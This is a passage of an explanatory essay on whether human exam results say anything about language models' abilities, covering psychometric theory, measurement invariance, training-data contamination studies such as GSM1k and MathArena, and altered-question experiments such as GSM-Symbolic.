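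A correlation of 0.82 is high enough to support fairly confident conclusions about individuals. If both scores follow bell curves, a student one standard deviation above average on the SAT has about an 8% chance of being below average on *g*. For a student two standard deviations above average, the chance is about 0.2%. At a correlation of 0.5, the bottom of Frey's range, the chances rise to 28% and 12%. Even among people below average on *g*, nearly all can work out that a shop that closes at six will be shut at seven. A person who passes a law exam can almost always make simple inferences like this, so nobody tests law graduates on them.

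Exam scores also predict later results. Frey describes a sample of nearly 250,000 students in which adding SAT scores to high school grades improved the prediction of first-year college grades by about 15%. SAT scores also helped predict which students would return for a second year.

Exam scores can predict other abilities without a single general ability behind them all. *The Role of Non-Cognitive Factors in the SAT Remains Unclear* defends process overlap theory, which holds that different tests draw on overlapping mental processes, especially those involved in attention and working memory. On this theory, the overlap makes scores correlate even though no general ability exists. Exams could predict other abilities equally well if the theory were true, so successful prediction would not by itself show that a person or a model has a general ability.

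A rise in scores over time is also harder to interpret than a difference between two people. Average scores on intelligence tests have risen from one generation to the next, a trend called the Flynn effect. If only *g* had risen, each part of a test would have gained in proportion to how strongly it is related to *g*. *To g or Not to g?* examined children aged 7 to 15 and found that eight of the 11 subtests departed from this pattern, though only modestly. A rise in *g* alone described the data reasonably well, but not completely.

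### What practice does to a score

Practice can raise a test score more than it raises the ability the test measures. According to *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of computer-written test questions, people who take the same ability test twice gain 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations on average. That would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 65th percentile. The gain is 0.22 to 0.23 when the second test is a different version. But if the new version changes only surface features of the questions, people often gain almost as much as on an identical test, so they must be learning something about the type of question, not just remembering the answers.

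Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007), in *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests*, looked at what these extra points mean by studying 941 candidates who took a high-stakes ability test. Scores from the first attempt showed no measurement bias. Consistent with the narrow reading, scores from a second attempt were less strongly related to *g* and more strongly related to memory, and they no longer predicted the outcome the test was supposed to predict.

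Practice doesn't always have this effect. In *Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings* (2005), second-attempt scores on a knowledge test predicted later performance better than first-attempt scores, which makes sense if some candidates had studied the subject in between. But people who passed on the first attempt did better in their later studies than people who got the same score on the second. Some training may also have much broader effects. *We Can Boost IQ* revisits a training experiment by the psychologist Kvashchev that used 28 tests, and reports roughly equal effects on solving new problems and on acquired knowledge.

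Whole school systems have also gained on one test without gaining as much on another. Education Week (2008) reports that fourth-grade reading scores in Kentucky rose sharply on the state's own test between 1992 and 1994 but slipped slightly on a separate national test. Koretz called the state gains "bogus". In Texas during the 1990s, minority students gained much more on the state test than on the national one. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) describes an earlier, direct check, in which pupils in one large school district took an unfamiliar test of the same material. They appeared to know much less than their usual scores suggested.

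The SAT remains useful despite coaching, however. Frey says commercial test preparation produces modest gains at best. A student has a few months to prepare and a human memory, which limits how far preparation can raise the score without raising the ability. Nobody has shown that a similar limit applies to a language model.

### The argument against carrying exam results over to models

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of the argument in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2023. They suspected that GPT-4 had seen some of its exam questions in training, because it solved older coding problems but not recent ones. But they thought that comparing its scores with people's would be flawed even without leaked questions. They treated memorisation as a matter of degree, since a model that has never seen a particular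 question has still seen many similar ones and can answer it with much shallower reasoning than a person needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work. Professional exams also overemphasize subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and underemphasize practical skills. They credit the linguist Emily Bender with concluding that tests designed for people lack construct validity for bots.

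Mitchell (2023) points out in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* that examiners assume people can't memorise vast collections of text related to the questions, and that someone who answers a question correctly can apply the same understanding elsewhere. A professor had given ChatGPT an A+ for its answer to a business school question. To test the second assumption, Mitchell asked ChatGPT about the same concept in different words, and its answer was incoherent.

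Mitchell argued again in June 2026, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI systems. Riemer and Peter, writing for the University of Sydney in January 2026, go further. They say that a good bar exam result reasonably predicts that a person will be a competent lawyer, but that for AI the exam measures "only performance on the test itself".

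Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. An exam tells us about a person's wider abilities because people have limited memories and can usually apply what they understand to new cases.
2. A language model has trained on so many similar questions that memory can do far more of the work.
3. A model can therefore pass with shallower reasoning than a person would need.
4. Real work sometimes requires the deeper reasoning.
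5. A model's exam result therefore tells us very little about how well it will do real work.

### How memory changes the value of a pass

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on memory. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that 1,000 people take a law exam, and that 500 of them reason well and 500 reason badly. Of the good reasoners 90% pass, and of the weak reasoners 5% pass. That makes 450 good reasoners and 25 weak ones with a pass, so the chance that someone who passed reasons well is

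450 / (450 + 25) = 95%

Now suppose that the weak reasoners have such good memories that 70% of them pass. The questions are the same and the good reasoners do as well as before, but 350 weak reasoners now pass too:

450 / (450 + 350) = 56%

A pass is close to proof of good reasoning in the first case, but in the second, someone who passes is only slightly more likely than not to be a good reasoner. How much a pass shows depends on the ratio of good reasoners' pass rate to weak reasoners' pass rate, which falls from 18 to about 1.3. A pass would carry no information only if both groups passed equally often. A fail is still fairly informative in the second case, since 150 of the 200 people who fail are weak reasoners.

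What a pass shows also depends on the share of candidates who reason well. If only one in ten did, a candidate who passed would have a 67% chance of being a good reasoner in the first case and a 12.5% chance in the second. Examiners have a rough idea of this share among law graduates from long experience, but nobody has comparable experience with a new kind of model. This helps explain why people who start with different expectations draw such different conclusions from the same score.

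A memory good enough for the bar exam is probably also good enough for a medical exam, so using many exams, such as the 34 tests in OpenAI's table for GPT-4, may not solve the problem. If the results were independent, ten passes in a row at rates of 90% and 70% would raise the confidence from 56% to over 92%. But in the extreme case where the same candidates pass every exam, ten passes provide no more evidence than one.

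Real models don't divide neatly into good and weak reasoners, and we can't tell from the example which pass rate is realistic. To find out, researchers have to use questions where memory helps less.

### Measurement invariance

In the position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2026, first posted in July 2025), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues restate the objection in terms of test theory. They compare giving a human test to a model with attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

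They separate two possible faults. Test designers choose and tune questions using answers from a particular group, such as English-speaking adults, and a model doesn't belong to that group. The trait itself may also fail to transfer, because psychologists defined it from regularities in human behaviour. Before anyone reads a model's score as evidence of a human trait, Sühr and colleagues want a check for measurement invariance, which is the condition that a test relates to ability in the same way in two populations. If X stands for the answers, ξ (xi) for the ability and g for the group, the condition is

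F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the probability distribution of the answers. In other words, once we know the taker's ability, it makes no difference to the answers we expect whether the taker is a person or a model. The two groups may still differ in average ability.

In the item response model introduced earlier, invariance means that each question has the same difficulty b and discrimination a for both groups. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the questions on a law test ask for definitions and half ask the taker to apply the law to new facts. Let θ be the ability to apply the law. For people, every question has b = 0 and a = 1. For models, which have read many definitions, the definition questions have b = −2.

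A model with θ = 0 then gets 88% of the definitions right and 50% of the application questions, or 69% overall. A person with the same total would have a θ of 0.8 and get 69% of the application questions right. Anyone who interprets the model's total as if it were a person's will therefore overestimate its success at applying the law by 19 percentage points.

To check for invariance, researchers would give the test to many people and many models, estimate each question's a and b separately for each group, put the estimates on a common scale and compare them. A question shows differential item functioning if it is harder for one group than for equally able members of another. Koretz and McCaffrey (2005), in *Using IRT DIF methods to evaluate the validity of score gains*, used this idea to examine whether rising school scores were genuine. They compared states with large and small gains on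 a national mathematics test between 1990 and 2000, question by question.

The comparison can only detect an advantage that is larger on some questions than on others. If memory makes every question easier for models by the same amount, the result looks exactly like higher ability, because lowering every b has the same effect on the answers as raising θ. Researchers need evidence from outside the test to detect an advantage that is the same on every question.

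It is also unclear what would count as a population of models. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but that many are variants of a few originals. Researchers can instead ask one model the same questions many times, but 100 runs of GPT-4 are not equivalent to 100 independent candidates.

Sühr and colleagues did this with a personality questionnaire. For the statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", they estimated the loading, which measures how strongly an answer reflects the trait behind it. In a sample of 470 people, the loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait accounted for 36% of the variation in answers (0.60 squared). Over 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for only about 6%. They also had to drop 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. *Challenging the Validity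 of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also found that loadings differed substantially between models and people.

Simpler quality checks can miss such failures. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers didn't fit the structure found in people, but Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, could still look acceptable. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) used a scale of computer skills that researchers had calibrated on people. Alpha was 0.965 for people and 0.944 for characters played by a language model, but the model's scores were much higher on average and their spread was 39% narrower.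 These differences don't violate invariance by themselves, but anyone who looked only at alpha would have missed them.

The personality results are weaker evidence about exams than Sühr and colleagues suggest, because a model can call itself inventive when it isn't, while correctly solving a legal problem is itself successful performance. The closest evidence for exams comes from attempts to use models as stand-ins for students. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that questions harder for people are often harder for models too, but that the agreement varies widely between subjects and tests. Invariance may therefore hold roughly on some exams and fail badly on others.

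### Which steps survive

The objection to the human scale still holds. Without a check for invariance, converting a model's score into a human percentile or school grade doesn't justify conclusions about its other abilities. But the score can still be informative, just as a thermometer with the wrong numbers can show which of two rooms is warmer. GPT-4's 85-point lead over GPT-3.5 on the bar exam shows that it is much better at answering bar exam questions.

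Sühr and colleagues accept part of this reply, agreeing that benchmarks are useful for ranking models and have helped drive progress. But they add that rankings carry over reliably from one test to another only when the models have the same training data, so this doesn't support ranking people and models together. Even among models, an average can mislead. MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so training a model on law can raise its average without making it more intelligent in general.

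Researchers could also establish validity for models from scratch. Sühr and colleagues use a definition under which a test is valid if the ability being tested exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. Psychologists took decades to show that working memory is distinct from short-term memory in people, but researchers studying models can change the training data and see how the score changes. Riemer and Peter assume the outcome of this research before anyone has done it when they claim that a model's result measures only performance on the test.

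The claim about memory also holds, but only as a reason to give a pass less weight, and it doesn't show how much less. In the invented example, a pass still raised the chance of good reasoning from 50% to 56%, and the second figure would be higher if the questions were less like those in the training text.

A model's reasoning isn't necessarily shallow because its method differs from a person's. A different method can work just as widely. Riemer and Peter emphasise that people have bodies, needs and direct experience of the world, but they don't explain why a legal argument requires any of these. In Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a critic quotes defenders of AI who call the demand for a body anthropocentric, since people would consider a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio. The critic finds the accusation unfair. Whichever side is right, it is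 more useful to ask where a method stops working.

Clever Hans, a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, is the classic example of getting right answers without the skill being tested. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst had to run experiments to discover that Hans was reading the questioner's facial expressions. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. His method was shallow because it depended on something unrelated to arithmetic. Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a lecture she gave in 2025.

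Similar experiments have shown that language models use shortcuts. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes one that used a common-sense test in which the taker decides what a pronoun refers to. Researchers altered the sentences until they made no sense, so no one should have scored above the 50% expected from guessing. An older model, RoBERTa, still scored at least 60%, which means it was getting some answers from statistical clues in the wording.

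The gap can also be smaller. Mitchell's group asked models and people to explain their solutions to simple visual puzzles. When the models had the right answer, they gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The other 30% of explanations were wrong or fitted the examples for an unintended reason. These results justify some suspicion of a model's correct answers, even though most came with the intended rule.

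The argument also needs predictions that could turn out to be false. Sühr and colleagues demand the same of people who claim that models have human traits. They cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wanted theories to face "grave danger" from tests they could easily fail. A critic who answers every new success by saying that the model must have seen something similar makes no such prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor did make one, that a model will have little to draw on when a lawyer asks about a new technology or a new judicial decision. Researchers can test this with rulings issued after a model's training data ends.

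Mitchell's reworded business question was also a fair test, and GPT-3.5 failed it. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's post then tried the same prompt on GPT-4 and reported a correct answer every time. The trial was brief and informal, but it shows how quickly a specific failure can go out of date. The Yale Review essay itself credits AI systems with helping to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, which had no existing solution to memorise. The general claim that models can only reason shallowly is therefore false, though it may still be true of a particular model on a particular kind of task.

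The earlier steps therefore don't support the conclusion about real work. Exams may still be a poor guide to a model's usefulness, because they leave out so much of a professional's job, but showing that requires evidence about the work itself. No More Marking suggests giving models a probationary period, as employers do with people. It denies that this unfairly changes the standard, since the same principle has always applied to human candidates. The company already had two results of this kind from its own business, school assessment. An AI tool was faster and more accurate than people at spotting blank sheets that teachers had uploaded by mistake, while ChatGPT was worse than people at judging pupils' writing.

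## Leaked questions and newly written exams

Training data can help a model answer an exam question in several ways. It may contain the exact question, so the model can recall the answer. It may contain a near copy, such as the same problem with different names and numbers, so the model can recall the method. Or it may contain hundreds of questions of the same type, which help the model as past papers help a student. Only the exact and near copies count as contamination.

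Developers can search their training data for copies of exam questions. Outsiders usually can't, so they compare a model's scores on old questions with its scores on questions written after its training ended.

### OpenAI's search for copies

OpenAI searched GPT-4's pre-training data for the exam questions used to test the model. It first removed everything except letters and digits from the questions and the training data. It then picked three random 50-character strings from each question and flagged the question if any of them appeared in the training data.

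This works well for nearly exact copies. Suppose a website has a copy of a 400-character question with one digit changed in the middle. Of the question's 351 possible 50-character strings, 50 contain that digit. The chance that all three random strings contain it is about 0.3%, so the search nearly always finds the copy. But if the copy has a new name, number or word at least once every 50 characters, every possible string contains a change and the search misses the copy. It misses paraphrases and translations for the same reason.

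OpenAI acknowledged that text matching could miss copies with small differences. Narayanan and Kapoor, in AI Snake Oil, called the method "superficial and sloppy" and recommended comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They admitted, however, that there is no objective way to decide how similar is too similar. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) likewise warns that matching text isn't enough, because contamination ranges from exact copies to overlap in meaning.

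The search could also flag too many questions. It didn't check the answers, so a flag doesn't mean that the solution was in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI flagged all of the GRE Writing questions and 92% of the AP English Literature questions, yet GPT-4's scores on these exams were among its weaker ones.

### Old and new programming problems

The best evidence that GPT-4 had memorised answers came from Codeforces, the programming contest site. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. According to AI Snake Oil, Horace He found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the old and recent problems had been equally hard for GPT-4, the chance that all ten it solved would be old ones is 1 in 184,756.

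The recent problems might have been harder, so Narayanan and Kapoor tried easy problems from different weeks of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. A gradual rise in difficulty wouldn't produce such a sudden break, especially not in the month when the training data ended. GPT-4 also produced a link to the right contest when given only a problem's title, although it had no internet access.

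GPT-4 therefore couldn't do on new problems what it seemed to do on old ones, as the narrow reading predicts. But its success on old problems didn't inflate its published Codeforces rating, because OpenAI had based that rating on recent contests. Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't repeat the test on the other exams, because they had no clean way to sort those questions by date.

### Exams where leaks explain little

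If leaked answers had produced GPT-4's exam results, it should have done better on flagged questions than on unflagged ones. On several multiple-choice sections it did worse:

| Section | Questions flagged | Correct when flagged | Correct when not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 39% | 64% | 84% |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 71% | 88% |
| AP US History | 64% | 94% | 100% |
| AP World History | 27% | 100% | 93% |
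| AP English Literature | 82% | 76% | 60% |

GPT-4's estimated LSAT score rose from 161 to 167 without image input, and from 163 to 169 with it, when OpenAI counted only the questions not flagged for contamination. OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect on the results overall.

The table doesn't fully justify that conclusion. The flagged LSAT questions may have been harder, so GPT-4 might have scored even lower on them without the leaks. Some unflagged questions may also have had reworded copies in the training data. Still, the results would be hard to explain if GPT-4 had mostly recited answers. OpenAI found no overlap between the bar exam and its training data, so word-for-word copying probably doesn't explain why GPT-4 passed, though the search could have missed near copies.

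A new exam avoids these problems. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes giving GPT-4 a midterm from a class he had never taught before, so there were no earlier exams it could have seen. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class, and about 50 was enough for an A. One question asked how large a population must be before a pandemic measure costs more than it saves, and GPT-4 correctly calculated 80 million.

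This was one exam, and Caplan graded it himself, knowing that the answers were GPT-4's. He doesn't seem to have been generous. GPT-4's lowest mark, 10 out of 15, was for its answer about universal basic income, and one of his readers complained that he had deducted points because the answer conflicted with his politics. The questions were new, but one asked for the argument of an essay that Caplan had already published, which might have been in GPT-4's training data.

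### GSM1k

Caplan had no old version of his exam to compare with the new one. To measure how much a familiar test exaggerates a model's ability, researchers need a second test of the same difficulty that no model has seen. Researchers at the data company Scale AI made one to match GSM8k, a popular set of about 8,500 grade school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the new set, GSM1k, which has 1,205 problems. As in GSM8k, each needs only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One problem is to find how many weeks Marge must work, at $15 an hour for 30 hours a week, to buy a $3,600 car.

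The team matched the two sets in stages. Writers saw three GSM8k problems that each took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new one that took as many, without using chatbots. Other people solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed every review. The answers to these problems tended to be slightly larger numbers than those in GSM8k, which can make a problem harder for a model, so the team dropped another 170 to correct for this.

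Zhang and colleagues then tested with people whether the new problems matched the old ones. Nineteen people who hadn't written any of the problems tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem from sets of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, and averaged 4.07 from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k. The new problems were therefore about as hard as the old ones, or slightly easier. Two models trained on older data also scored about the same on both sets, but one of them, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set, too few to show much of a difference.

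The team ran every model the same way on both sets, with five solved GSM8k problems in the prompt. A selection of the results:

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | −6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | −3 |
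| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | +4 |

Scores dropped for almost every size and version of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed a weaker form of the same pattern. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop.

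The results for single models are less reliable than those for model families. With a different prompt, whose solved examples didn't come from GSM8k, Phi-2's drop shrank from 6 points to 3, and DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL went from a gain of 3 points to a drop of 6. The DeepSeek model scored 19% on GSM8k with one prompt and 76% with the other, so the prompt that produced the 19% score was clearly a poor test of its mathematics.

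Even the models with the largest drops solved many new problems. Yi-6B-Chat kept about four-fifths of its score, and Phi-2 still solved half of the new set. Memory of GSM8k inflated these models' scores but can't have produced most of each score.

The leading models might have done well because their developers removed leaked questions more carefully, or because the models could solve arithmetic problems well enough without them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and they think it unlikely that the company cleaned the data only for its largest model.

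### The link with memorisation

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models with larger drops showed more signs of having memorised GSM8k. Language models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on. The team therefore calculated, for each GSM8k test problem,

(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the i-th token, p is the probability that the model gave it after seeing the tokens before it, and c is the number of characters. Dividing by c makes problems of different lengths comparable. A value closer to zero means that the model found the text more predictable, and so may have seen it before.

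The more predictable GSM8k was to a model, the more its score tended to drop. The rank correlation was 0.36 (p = 0.03). The abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the link much stronger, but the analysis itself reports it as the correlation. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the models' ranks, so most of that variation must have other causes.

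Leaked questions may not be the only reason scores drop on newly written exams. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it didn't assign the GSM8k text an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this scoring passed on the correct reasoning steps without the problems themselves. Developers may also collect practice problems that resemble a benchmark, or train several versions of a model and release the one with the best benchmark score. The Llemma models had a few GSM8k problems in their training data and assigned the text a high probability, but their scores hardly dropped.

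### Exams tested on release

Paying people to write and check GSM1k cost about $180,000. Mathematics competitions already produce new problems every year, and their organisers check that the problems are original. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on new competitions within hours or days of the problems' release, too soon for developers to train on them. The leaderboard marks any model that came out after the competition.

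They also looked for inflated scores on the 2024 AIME, an American high school contest. A model might score lower in 2025 because that year's problems were harder, so they used the human contestants as a reference. If students at a given percentile scored ten points lower in 2025, a model that matched them in 2024 should also have lost about ten points. Many models did better on the 2024 exam than this comparison predicted, often by 10% to 20%, and by about 40% for QwQ-Preview-32B. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less famous contest whose problems are probably less likely to be in the models' training data.

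Studies of written proofs give weaker evidence of leaks. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that, on a seven-point scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about one point higher on problems from before its training data ended, and o3 and DeepSeek-R1 each scored about 0.4 points higher. The pattern held for International Mathematical Olympiad problems but was mixed or reversed for some other contests, so differences in difficulty may explain part of it. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) compared famous contests with obscure ones, such as the Swiss olympiad, and concluded that any effect of contamination on proofs was probably small.

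Researchers can test models even sooner after the release of a national exam. South Korea isolates the people who write its college entrance exam for about 40 days beforehand, without phones or other outside contact. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) typed up all 46 mathematics questions within two hours of their release in November 2025 and gave them to 24 models. GPT-5 models scored the full 100 points in a few set-ups, and three models from other developers scored above 97. GPT-5's score rose from 82.6 at a low reasoning setting to 100 at a high one, which used at least four times as many tokens.

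*GPT-6 Astra aces Korean college entrance exam* (The Korea Times, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra scored a perfect 450 across eight subjects of the 2026 exam. The questions and answers had been public for ten months, so Astra might have seen them. But GPT-5 models had earned perfect mathematics scores within hours of the exam, so Astra could have earned its mathematics score without having seen the questions.

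The next exam took place that November. The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026) describes a reporter's test in which Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 mathematics and English reading questions correctly. The free version of ChatGPT got every English question right but only 32 of the 46 mathematics questions, mostly because it left 12 unconfirmed. The models had different settings and tools, so their scores aren't a fair ranking.

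Competitions also became too easy for the best models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper on the MathArena project, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the AIME and HMMT of February 2026. OpenAI released the model in April, after both contests, so leaks can't be strictly ruled out. The result from the December 2025 Putnam competition, a proof contest for undergraduates, is more reliable because the team entered only systems that already existed and the official jury graded their proofs. A DeepSeek model working with extra software scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

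### Private test sets

Another way to prevent leaks is to keep the questions secret. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, GPT-4 scored 95.3% on a private set of questions and 95.6% on a public set that had been kept out of its training, so the public score doesn't appear inflated.

Balunovic and colleagues point out that outsiders can't check results on private tests, and that the tests' owners may give only some companies access. Private tests are also hard to keep secret, because anyone who tests a commercial model has to send the questions to its developer. Zhang and colleagues didn't expect developers to train on GSM1k questions received this way, but they kept some additional problems out of the test in case it leaked.

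*Uncheatable Eval* measures how well models predict newly published text instead of using a set of questions, so there is no fixed list of answers to leak. This protects well against memorisation, but predicting text is very different from solving a legal or mathematical problem.

### Practice on past papers

A model can't recall the answers to a new exam if the questions really are new, its training ended before the exam came out, and it can't look the answers up online. Even contests that check for originality sometimes include questions that aren't new. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online. Most of the eight were among the easier problems, and they didn't change the overall results.

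Pyeon and colleagues' two-hour schedule ensured that no model had trained on the exact exam questions. Their claim that it also ruled out training on similar problems is too strong, because the Korean exam has kept the same layout since 2022, down to the question type and number of points at each position, so past papers are excellent preparation for the next one.

Models train on past exam questions. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) compares 135 AIME problems with DAPO, a public set of training problems, and finds that 53 overlap. Removing these and two others left only six of the 60 problems from 2022 and 2023. *Seirênes* (2026) tests on the 2026 AIME, which came out after the models it started from. That protects the test from leaked answers, but a model can still benefit from having practised on years of AIME problems.

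OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on some of the GSM8k practice problems to improve its mathematical reasoning, and warned that the model's GSM8k score therefore reflected something between ability on an unfamiliar test and preparation for GSM8k in particular. GPT-4 then scored slightly higher on GSM1k than on GSM8k. It hadn't memorised the answers to GSM1k, but Zhang and colleagues had made the new problems as similar as possible to the GSM8k problems it was trained on.

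The practice does seem to help with more than one contest. Balunovic and colleagues found that models ranked in much the same order on AIME, HMMT and CMIMC, another university-run competition, with correlations above 0.8. But all three ask for short answers to high school competition problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes a test that is less like an exam, with 103 questions taken from the abstracts of research papers that appeared between January and April 2026. GPT-5.5 answered 74% of them without web access. Its training data may include a few of those papers, and developers could build practice questions from older abstracts, but this result is much harder to attribute to past exams.

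## Altered questions and the order of difficulty

A newly written exam can show that a model solves questions it hasn't seen before, but it reveals little about how. Researchers can learn more by altering old questions in ways that shouldn't matter to anyone who understands them, such as changing a name or adding an irrelevant detail. If the score falls sharply, some of the original correct answers probably depended on the familiar versions of the questions.

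Comparing scores on original and altered questions tests reasoning only if the alterations don't make the questions harder or less clear. Larger numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and an added sentence can change what a sensible reader thinks the question is asking. In either case, people's scores would fall too. The best version of the experiment therefore gives both the original and altered questions to people as well as models, but researchers rarely do this.

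### Changed names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 questions from GSM8k, the set of grade school word problems that GSM1k imitates, into templates by replacing the names, foods, currencies and numbers with variables. They also set conditions for the new values, such as that the answer must be a whole number. A program then filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 questions that need the same steps as the originals.

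They later added an irrelevant clause to each template as well. A selection of the results:

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 54.1% |
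| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Most of the 25 models scored a few points lower when the questions had new names and numbers, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some original questions had leaked into the training data. They also proposed that models match a question to similar ones from training and copy the steps, rather than reasoning formally.

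The small drops are weak evidence for this. A model that solves 80% of such questions on average will typically score about four points above or below that on any particular 100 by chance. Nearly all the models did better on the originals, but this could still be chance, because they all answered the same 100 questions. If those questions happened to have easy numbers, all the models' scores would drop on the altered versions.

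Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models. Their analysis gave each template its own difficulty, so that 50 versions of one question didn't count as 50 independent pieces of evidence. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and when the analysis allowed for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

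The remaining drops had more than one cause. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic, so its problem was probably calculation. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned in training. They didn't test OpenAI's models, but GPT-4o had lost almost nothing in the original experiment.

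### A clause that changes nothing

The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The added clause says that five of Sunday's kiwis were "a bit smaller than average". A small kiwi is still a kiwi, so the total is

44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 190

o1-mini and Llama-3-8B both worked out that Oliver picked 88 kiwis on Sunday. They then subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

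o1-preview's loss depends on the starting point. People often quote 17 points, which comes from comparing its 77.4% with its 94.9% on the full GSM8k test. The clause itself cost about 15 points, since the questions already had new names and numbers, on which o1-preview scored 92.7%.

The extra length of the questions can't explain this loss. In another test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses that did change the answer. In one question, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that, or $31 in total. A harder version lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24, and then takes 25% off bills over $10, which reduces it to $18. With two such additions, Gemma-2-9B-it fell from 79.1% to 41.8% and GPT-4o from 94.9% to 88.0%. o1-preview scored 94.0%, slightly more than on the shorter questions.

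o1-preview could therefore handle more steps, but often couldn't tell that a clause required no step. Using every number is a good habit for school exercises, because they rarely contain a number that doesn't matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues think that the models learned this habit from such exercises in their training data.

In a follow-up test, adding eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause to the prompt made little difference for most models, although some of the weaker ones improved a lot. Llama-3-8B did no better after eight examples whose solutions ignored an irrelevant clause. These results are close to what the narrow reading predicts, since accuracy fell further as the questions became less like ordinary exercises.

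### Medical questions without the right answer

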